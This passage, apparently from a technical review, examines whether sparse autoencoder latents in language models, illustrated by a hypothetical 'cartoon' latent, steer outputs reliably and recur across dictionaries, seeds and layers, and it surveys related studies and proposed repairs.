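| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
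| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two rows for latents show that much of the detection problem came from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the label and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary often contained a good detector under a different label. A simple difference of means still scored slightly higher.

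Choosing a better detector did not improve steering. The probe, for example, was one of the best detectors but almost the worst at steering. A direction can separate cartoon passages from others because it tracks something that happens to accompany cartoons, or because it cancels out noise. Adding that direction to the activation won't necessarily make the model write about cartoons.

Prompting has an advantage here because chat models learn to follow written requests. It is therefore a fair standard for controlling a model, but the difference of means is a better comparison for testing whether a latent has the effect its label suggests. The difference of means beat latents in steering by a much smaller margin than prompting did.

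For every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept score also fell once the steering was strong enough. The low average for latents is therefore partly due to damage to the rest of the response.

### Input-type and output-type latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that many of the latents tested in AxBench were always unlikely to steer well. They distinguished latents that track what is in the text from latents that make the model more likely to output certain words. Their measures of both kinds start from the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction promotes most.

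The input score is the share of the latent's strongest firings that fall on one of these 20 tokens. To calculate the output score, the researchers run the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without the latent raised. Each time, they take whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest as the next word and compute

P = (1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P when the latent is raised minus P when it isn't. Because the vocabulary is so large, the first factor in P is close to 1 for any token ranked near the top. A score of 0.8 therefore means roughly that raising the latent gave one of its promoted tokens an 80% chance of coming next.

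A latent for the word "primary" at layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues raised it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 that promoted forms of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising it by a suitable amount made the model continue "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Raising even this latent too strongly made the model repeat "hair" endlessly.

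The researchers scored 100 random latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were generally high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the middle usually scored low on both.

This probably applies to the cartoon latents in published dictionaries. Latent 1343 in Gemma 2 2B is at layer 4 of 26, so it is more likely to be an input-type latent, useful for detecting text about animation but poor at making the model produce it. The GPT-2 latent that promotes "-ishly" and "-ists" resembles the one for "primary", so raising it on an unrelated prompt might make the model write the endings of "cartoonish" and "cartoonists" without mentioning a cartoon.

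Both scores depend on particular words. A latent that made the model describe a coyote running off a cliff, without using any of the latent's 20 promoted tokens, would have a low output score despite producing a cartoon. This may explain why the middle layers look unpromising by these measures, even though the Golden Gate Bridge latent and Llama's coffee latent came from those layers. Later layers can turn a change in the middle of the model into words that the decoder direction alone doesn't predict. For a visual concept, the relevant output could also be a drawing, which a model can write as SVG code or ASCII characters.

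The late-layer results are harder to reconcile with Ronge and colleagues' impression that steering has little effect there. The difference may arise because activations grow larger in deeper layers, as Ronge and colleagues observed, so a fixed coefficient gives a relatively smaller push. Arad and colleagues instead scaled the push by the strongest latent's activation on the prompt.

On AxBench, choosing latents by output score raised steering performance in Gemma 2 9B considerably:

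| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement was present before filtering, so that part must come from other differences between the two set-ups. Filtering accounts for most of the improvement at layer 20. The filtered averages describe only the latents that passed, which is reasonable for someone choosing a latent to steer with. But if the latent for "cartoon" fails the filter, a higher average for the rest doesn't help to steer towards cartoons.

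*Steering LLMs?* labelled latents with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". It matched each tag with a latent that fired on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the clamping strength separately for each latent. On several of the sites, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

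Some of the improvement probably comes from simpler concepts, since prompting also scored higher with these labels than with Neuronpedia's. But easier labels alone wouldn't explain why the gap between latents and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed. The study also filtered latents by output score, but leaving out that filter made only a modest difference, which is surprising given Arad and colleagues' layer 20 figures. This way of matching may already exclude many of the latents that steer badly, because a latent that fires throughout a long post about baseball may be tracking the subject rather than a single word.

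### Experiments that remove a latent

Most published interventions raise latents, so there is less evidence about removing them. The Arabic-script and first-letter experiments measured what a model lost when researchers set a latent to zero. Templeton and colleagues did this one latent at a time for two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet. One prompt, which required the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, activated latents for Bryant, the Los Angeles Lakers, California and capitals.

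How strongly a latent fired had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of removing it. Attribution, which takes less compute because it estimates a latent's effect on the answer without removing it, had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effect. Two prompts are a small sample, but the latent that fires most strongly on the word "cartoon" may not be the one the model relies on for its answer, so looking for a cartoon feature by inspection could be misleading.

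One latent in Claude fired on many kinds of programming mistake, from misspelled variables to division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues raised it on correct code, Claude predicted an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made Claude predict the result the code would have given without the bug. The latent clearly affects how Claude deals with errors, but they did not claim that it covers all of them. They suspected that many other latents represent different kinds of mistake.

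Ronge and colleagues gave Llama a prompt about a part of the Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. Lowering the coffee latent changed the model's answer from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural", followed by text about vitamins and protein. This looks like suppression of the concept, but it is a single example, and the negative coefficient may have pushed the model away from coffee instead of only removing the latent's contribution.

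Suppressing a latent can be misleading because it may remove a word without removing the concept. On a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model originally wrote "coffin", but with the "coff" latent suppressed at a coefficient of −20, it wrote about a casket. Similarly, if a model with its "cartoon" latent removed started writing "animated film", counting the word "cartoon" would make the latent look necessary for the concept, when it was necessary only for writing that word.

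Suppression has worked in at least one practical case. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and others that used latents to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code. No other method in that comparison achieved a better balance between suppressing regular expressions and preserving the model's other abilities.

A useful test of a cartoon latent would set it to zero while the model answered questions about animated characters, comic strips and how characters hang in the air after running off a cliff. Some of the questions would not use the word "cartoon". For comparison, the test would also remove random latents that fired equally strongly on the same tokens. If removing the cartoon latent made the model much worse at the cartoon questions but only slightly worse at questions about photographs, that would be evidence that the model needs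 the latent to answer questions about cartoons.

### From an intervention to a location

A successful intervention shows that a latent can affect the output, but the model may also represent the concept elsewhere. Many directions can have the same effect. Suppose later layers read "cartoon" along the direction (1, 0), and a dictionary has two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each contributes 0.8 along (1, 0), so both steer towards cartoons equally well, even though the angle between them is about 74 degrees. A researcher who tests only one will see a clear effect and may conclude that that latent is the cartoon feature.

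Something similar seems to happen in real dictionaries. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared ways of choosing latents across several steering methods and tasks. Latents whose directions were close to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, and choosing only those with the highest statistical scores was not the best strategy. The study suggests also including related latents produced by feature splitting. If a group works better than its highest-scoring members, successful steering with one latent is weak evidence that that latent alone represents the concept.

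Removing one latent can understate its role if the model has backup copies, because the model can still use another copy. This is a practical concern in Llama, which has five coffee latents at a single layer, so any test of necessity should remove related latents together as well as separately. Even removing them together at one layer could miss copies at later layers.

Strong pushes are also hard to interpret because they can take the activation outside the range the model normally encounters. Most transformers rescale activations before each layer uses them. Suppose an activation has length 30, and a researcher adds a perpendicular push of length 50. The new length is √(30² + 50²), or about 58. After rescaling to a fixed length, the original activation has only about half its former strength. The cartoon signal is now very strong and the information about the question is weak, which could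 help explain why models follow instructions less well as steering gets stronger. *Steering LLMs?* describes steering with latents as a controlled form of damage to the model. The effect of a smaller push, within the latent's normal range, is better evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use.

The problem of inferring location from interventions predates steering with sparse autoencoders. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, which begins by adding random noise to the tokens for the subject. For "The Space Needle", the noise cut the probability of the correct city, "Seattle", from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied activations from an undisturbed run into a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Layers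 that restored most of it presumably carried the information.

Next they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer. Editing did not work best where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

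The average edit success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. A researcher could therefore have edited almost any of these layers successfully and taken that as proof that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues point out that many earlier studies had checked their claims about location this way, without testing whether the same change was possible elsewhere. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, editing success did become related to the tracing results, but it still depended far more on the choice of layer.

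These experiments changed weights to rewrite single facts, so the figures don't carry over directly to latents and general concepts. Later work on latents gives mixed evidence on whether finding where a concept is active tells us where to intervene. In Claude, how strongly a latent activated was a poor guide to the effect of removing it, and in AxBench, good detectors often steered badly. But *Steering LLMs?* found that latents matched to topics by their activity alone often did steer towards those topics, which its authors had not expected. Ronge and colleagues conclude that, for safety purposes, researchers should concentrate on predicting what an intervention does to the output and worry less about what a latent represents. That is sensible advice for controlling a model, but it leaves open whether the latent that produces cartoons is also where the model stores the concept.

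## Whether the same feature returns in another dictionary

A latent that steers a model towards cartoons may be an artifact of the dictionary it came from. Another training run might have split the same activations into one latent for comic strips and another for animated films, and a steering experiment on the first dictionary would not reveal this. If the model has a single cartoon feature, dictionaries for the same layer should contain it whatever their size or random seed, and dictionaries for neighbouring layers should contain a similar one.

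Latents are numbered arbitrarily, so comparing dictionaries requires a rule for when two latents count as the same. Most studies compare decoder directions and often accept a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Chance matches are unlikely even at that angle, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Another rule is to check whether the two latents fire on the same tokens. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the two rules agree well for pairs of latents with similar directions.

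Latents that fire together can still differ in which tokens they promote. Bricken and colleagues found two latents, from two separately trained models, that fired on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE. Their firing had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens had a negative correlation. Both strongly promoted the full stop that follows the abbreviation. Their effects differed only on tokens that were already very unlikely, so the difference probably had little effect on the models' predictions.

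### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary take the place of one latent in a smaller dictionary. The one-layer study of 2023 found this with base64, a way of writing files as long strings of mostly letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the dictionary with 16,384 had many more.

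Two of the three latents were easy to explain. One fired mainly on letters and the other on digits. This distinction helps the model predict the next token, because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is normally followed by one without digits. The third latent had no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found that it fired on those containing readable text. One clue was a token that decodes to six spaces in a row.

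A "cartoon" latent could split in a similarly unexpected way. Someone might predict separate latents for comic strips and animated films, and instead find one for cartoon titles and another for plot descriptions. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents at one dictionary size could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so the relationship between sizes isn't always a branching tree.

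### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many latents in the larger two appeared dead in a sample of ten million tokens. The table also shows how many latents replaced the smallest dictionary's "San Francisco" latent.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents, roughly | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
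| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

Besides split latents, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes. None of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

To find out which concepts get a latent, the team took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They ran each name through Claude, took the five latents that fired most strongly on its last token, and had Claude label them. A person judged whether any label specifically identified the concept. The team also counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

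Common names nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one if it occurred slightly less than once per *n* tokens, where *n* is the number of live latents. If "cartoon" occurs once in 50,000 tokens and the name of a minor comic strip once in 5 million, all three dictionaries would probably have a latent for cartoons, but only the largest would be likely to have one for the strip. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

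A missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. Some of the other boroughs may have had a latent that ranked sixth or lower. The model can also identify a place through a combination of broader latents. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

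Under this rule, whether a dictionary has a "cartoon" latent depends partly on the dictionary's size. It is less clear whether the model's training data or the dictionary's matters. The dictionaries' training text closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment could not separate concepts that are rare in the model's data from concepts that are rare in the dictionary's.

### Stitching dictionaries together

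Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives what they call canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

The first method in "Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" copies a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. Suppose an activation contains the cartoon direction at strength 2. If the smaller dictionary has no latent for that direction, adding one supplies the missing 2 and the error falls. If it already has one, the reconstruction now contains the direction at strength 4 instead of 2, and the error rises. Latents that lower the error are called novel latents, and those that raise it are called reconstruction latents.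 A reconstruction latent can still replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

Latents whose similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to be novel. When a dictionary of 1,536 latents was compared with one of 768, 657 of the larger dictionary's latents (about 43%) fell below that threshold. One fired on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On tokens where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore missing information, not just representing it more coarsely. Error kept falling up to the largest dictionary, so the experiment found no size at which a dictionary was complete.

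Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary. This is the opposite of splitting, and sparsity can again explain it. Leask and colleagues use the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one. The second dictionary is sparser but has no latent for blue. A large dictionary might similarly have latents for political, children's and superhero cartoons but none for cartoons in general.

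"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes a search for latents that combine simpler concepts. A second sparse autoencoder, called a "meta-SAE", was trained on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital "E". It broke a rugby latent into units for sports, sports leagues, Ireland, actions and words beginning with "R".

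As a check, GPT-4o mini read the descriptions of the units in a latent's decomposition and tried to pick that latent from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The units also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size. However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained part might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The decomposition also depends on the meta-SAE's size and sparsity, so there is no more reason to consider its units basic than the latents they replace.

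### A change of random seed

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, and different sizes might reasonably give different levels of detail. The random seed only sets an autoencoder's starting weights, so if the model had a definite list of features and training recovered it, changing the seed should not change the list.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries from different random seeds on the same activations in the same order. They matched the latents in each pair one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. The figure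 was 42% for two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

Even with nine dictionaries trained from different seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one dictionary had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had labels that predicted well when they fired. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the second dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. So even if a "cartoon" latent has a clear label, another training run might not produce it.

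An earlier study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training was robust across two seeds. Part of the disagreement comes from the type of autoencoder. In GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between autoencoders that used ReLU and an L1 penalty than between those that used TopK. Dictionary size may also matter, since they found less overlap between larger dictionaries for Pythia 160M.

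Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this in the most detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and for each latent counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. The average latent returned in about 75% of them. They called a latent stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. The table compares three types of autoencoder at similar sparsity.

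| Type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures are more encouraging than the 30% for Llama, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller model and smaller dictionaries, and they compared only decoder directions. Neither study's figures hold for language models in general.

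The unstable latents also fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of automatic explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. This suggests that a latent that responds to "cart" inside longer words is less likely to return than one for animated films.

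A latent may not return if different sets of directions can represent the same activations equally well. For example, a model might store several related properties of cartoons in one plane. One dictionary could describe the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane as a sum of positive amounts of at most two of its directions. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the dictionaries share no latents. If activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither set fits them better, and the starting weights determine which one training produces.

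Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on invented data with 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of returning. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents of one run lay mostly in the same subspace as those of another (a subspace is the set of all mixtures of a group of directions). But by the paper's measure of effective dimension, that subspace took up about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents, so it is a very rough guide to where any one concept is.

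### Following a concept from layer to layer

A cartoon direction in the residual stream at layer 10 can persist at layer 11. Researchers can look for it by matching decoder directions between the dictionaries for neighbouring layers, and can repeat this across layers to follow the direction through the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in GPT-2, most latents with a match at the next layer were stable.

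A shared seed can make chains of matched latents look better than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Two dictionaries that start with identical weights and train on similar activations may end up with similar latents, even if different starting weights would have led to different ones. Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains some of the published success in matching latents across Gemma 2's layers.

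A chain also breaks if the model rotates a concept's direction between layers. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in 2024, avoid the matching step by training one dictionary on several layers together. In the basic version, the encoder reads the activations x₁, x₂ and so on from all the layers and gives each latent a single value:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

The decoder then rebuilds each layer separately, using a different set of directions for each:

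x̂ₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

A latent therefore has one value but a different decoder direction for each layer. Suppose a cartoon latent's decoder directions have lengths of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 at layers 4, 10, 16 and 22, so it contributes mostly to the middle of the model. If its directions at layers 10 and 16 have a similarity of only 0.3, someone comparing single-layer dictionaries would treat them as two unrelated latents.

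A crosscoder can also describe a feature that the model builds up over several layers. Templeton and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, and it was one reason they used the residual stream, where the contributions of earlier layers accumulate. But a crosscoder gives each latent one value for all layers, which assumes that the latent represents the same concept throughout. If the model represents "cartoon" as a word at layer 4 and as a topic at layer 16, a crosscoder may merge the two or give them separate latents, depending on which gives the lower training loss. Its latents can still split in a larger dictionary or change with the random seed.

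### Latents from models that have learned nothing

Some latents might return because of patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

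A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per dictionary, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the latent. In many settings, the random models scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

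The noise control helps explain the result. Even in a random transformer, "cartoon" starts from the same embedding every time, and random layers preserve much of the difference between that embedding and those of other words. A dictionary can learn to detect that difference, which would produce single-token latents like those from the one-layer model with shuffled weights.

This undermines using a high explanation score as proof that a latent reflects something the model learned. But Heap and colleagues say explicitly that the result does not show that dictionaries for trained models contain only trivial latents. They measured how widely each latent's firing was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents came to represent subjects instead of words. In random models the latents generally stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A latent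 that fires on "Bugs Bunny", "animated short" and "comic strip" is therefore much better evidence of learning than one that fires on "cartoon" alone.

Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, although many latents still had good explanation scores. Interventions provide separate evidence, because increasing a latent's activation in a random model can't make the model write about cartoons.

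### Proposed repairs

Most repairs are meant to keep a general latent, such as one for cartoons, alongside the more specific ones. Matryoshka dictionaries do this by requiring each of several nested subsets of the latents to rebuild the activation on its own. A small subset can include a cartoon latent but not a latent for every character. Since it must still rebuild activations from texts about Garfield, its cartoon latent has to fire on those texts, even if the full dictionary has a Garfield latent.

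In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with others on Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Matryoshka dictionaries had the lowest rates of splitting and absorption, but they were also the only ones whose reconstructions made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

Jin and colleagues' own method, cross-sample consistency regularisation, adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of texts instead of one text at a time. In the earlier Garfield example, where only the last of four cartoon texts is about Garfield, the L1 penalty adds up all the values. The new penalty instead takes the square root of the sum of squares of each latent's four values, then adds up the results for all the latents.

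| | Cartoon latent | Garfield latent | Sum of values | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Cartoon absorbed into Garfield | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1.41 | 4.41 | 1.73 + 1.41 = 3.15 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, but the sum of lengths is lower without it. In this example, the sum of lengths would no longer be lower without absorption if half the cartoon texts were about Garfield. The full method also multiplies the penalty by the squared similarity of the two decoder directions, so it penalizes the overlapping pair but not perpendicular latents.

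This method had the lowest rates of splitting and absorption among those that kept reconstruction quality. Jin and colleagues' mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption cases they checked. The benefits also appeared in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers warn that the penalty may suppress real distinctions between concepts whose directions partly overlap. Comic strips and animated films could easily be such concepts.

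Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent can have a more general parent and can fire only when the parent does. They also want the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept, because two latents can fire together without being parent and child. In one example, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. They train the levels of the tree to rebuild activations together, and report many more coherent parent-child pairs than in earlier dictionaries. The trees did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries, or better, on splitting, absorption and reconstruction.

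None of these results shows that the same "cartoon" latent would return in every run. Jin and colleagues repeated their main test with five seeds, but they compared average scores, not individual latents. Finding general latents in a dictionary designed to contain them is also weaker evidence that the model itself has them. To reduce variation between seeds, Gerasimov and colleagues pool latents from several runs, remove duplicates and start a new dictionary from those that return most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires several training runs, and because it selects latents that recur across dictionaries, it may leave out features that are real but hard to recover.

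### Maps at different scales, or no single list

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of true features, many of them in tight clusters. A smaller dictionary has too few latents to do this, so it returns one broader latent for each cluster. On this view, one "cartoon" latent in a small dictionary and a dozen narrower ones in a large dictionary are both correct, like a country on a world map and its provinces on a more detailed one. The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet and the splitting of the San Francisco feature both fit this view well.

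Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size gives the correct list of features, but they leave open whether such a list exists. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations. The map analogy fits poorly when a latent combines several from a smaller dictionary, since provinces don't normally belong to several countries. It fits even worse when dictionaries of the same size differ because of their random seeds, since two maps at the same scale should agree.

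Still, disagreement between dictionaries does not prove that the model has no definite features. Gerasimov and colleagues built 20 features into the plane in their invented data, and the dictionaries still divided the plane differently each time, so the disagreement there came from the method of recovering the features.

To decide between the two views for "cartoon", researchers could train about ten dictionaries at each of two sizes and collect every latent that fires on cartoon texts. If the map view is right, one general latent should return in nearly all the smaller dictionaries, and the larger ones should repeatedly divide it in the same way. If some runs instead separated comic strips from films while others separated children's cartoons from political ones, there would be no reason to call any single latent the cartoon feature. The latents from different runs might still span the same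 few dimensions. The model would then have a definite region for cartoons, but no single direction within it that every dictionary finds.

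## Visual and stylistic concepts in text, code and images

Even a latent that appeared in every dictionary might cover only part of what "cartoon" means. The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, and a text either refers to it or doesn't. "Cartoon" names both a kind of object, such as a newspaper strip, and a style of drawing that can be used for any subject. A cartoon of the bridge is in that style but is about the bridge, whereas a photograph of an animator at work is about cartoons but isn't in that style.

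A style also belongs to a whole picture or passage, whereas most dictionaries describe one token at a time. Suppose a cartoonish way of telling a story adds 0.15 to each token's activation when projected onto some direction, while the rest of the content makes that projection vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. On any one token, the variation hides the style. Averaging over 200 tokens reduces the variation to 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, if it is independent from token to token, which makes the style easy to detect. But training is unlikely to use one of a dictionary's few active latents for a signal so weak on each token.

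### Eyes in prose, ASCII art and code

A language model can handle some drawings as text. ASCII art builds a picture from keyboard characters, and SVG describes a drawing's shapes in code. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) used sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude models to study both. They published the work in a set of informal updates and asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

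Researchers started with smiley faces that Claude had drawn in ASCII and SVG, removed any comments or descriptions, and ran the drawings through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One latent fired on the eyes of the ASCII face, on the corresponding shapes in the SVG code, and on prose about eyes in several languages, so it was not responding only to the word "eye" or to a particular character.

The latent depended heavily on context. It did not fire on an @ sign alone, but it did once a few characters above the sign had outlined the top of a head. In SVG, a single circle for the face was enough. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes before the rest of the drawing, the latent stopped firing, even though the complete face was still there. The model computes the latent's activation at the eyes before it reaches the face, so the result is probably not explained by the fact that SVG paints shapes in the order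 the code lists them and a filled face listed later would cover the eyes.

The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant) gave similar results on a more detailed drawing of a dog. Latents for eyes, mouths and noses fired most strongly on the matching parts of the drawing, and the same latents fired on the ASCII face. When the researchers moved the four lines of code that defined the dog's eyes and pupils, the eye latent lost much of its response only to the circle at the very top of the file, ahead of the torso. The eye latent also fired to some extent on the ears and nose.

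The mouth latent misfired more obviously. It normally fired most on one of the dog's jowls. After the researchers moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes, it fired most on the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle, and still fired on the bell. The researchers suggest that such a shape could easily be a mouth in another drawing, but they leave open whether the latent fired on the collar because of its shape or because it was close to the eyes.

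Order also mattered in a person's drawing of a dog. The code listed the nose before the eyes, and no nose latent fired. Moving the nose after the eyes made one fire. Unless shapes overlap, their order in the code doesn't change how the drawing looks, so the latent can fail to fire on a nose that anyone would recognise in the picture. These latents seem to reflect how the model currently classifies a shape, based on the code so far. A latent for cartoon drawings might similarly fire only after enough of the drawing has appeared.

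The evidence is less clear on how much the latents depend on appearance. Tarng and colleagues report that the colour of the circles affected the eye latent in Haiku, but they also describe the latents in both models as fairly resilient to changes in colour or radius. A yellow circle may help establish that a drawing is a face without being essential. In a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, a latent for a soft or fluffy texture fired on the wings. Texture is closer to a style of drawing than an eye is, but this latent still describes the surface of one object rather than the style of the whole drawing.

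### Turning a smile into a frown

Tarng and colleagues tested whether latents could also change a drawing. They gave the Sonnet 4.5 base model the code for a yellow smiley face and asked for a simple SVG in a similar style. Without steering, the model produced nearly the same face, with a slightly lower smile. They then steered the model with latents they had found through plain sentences about smiles, eyes or cats.

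Lowering a "say smile" latent produced a frowning face, and lowering it less produced a straight mouth. Changing the same latent turned the ASCII smile into a frown. Raising a "say cat" latent added ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and raising a "say wrinkles" latent added wrinkles.

The "say smile" latent is an output-type latent, and the frown is informative because the model can draw it without writing "smile" or "frown". In the original code, the mouth is a curve with both ends at height 60 and a control point at height 80. SVG measures height downwards, so this curve is a smile. Changing the 80 to 60 would flatten the mouth, and 40 would make it frown. Later layers must therefore have turned a push away from the word "smile" into different coordinates or another change with the same effect.

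Steering worked better with output-type latents than with input-type ones, as it did in ordinary text. Tarng and colleagues give examples instead of success rates, and they don't report removing latents to see whether the model could still draw or recognise a face. The frown came from negative steering, so it doesn't show that the model needs this latent to draw a smile.

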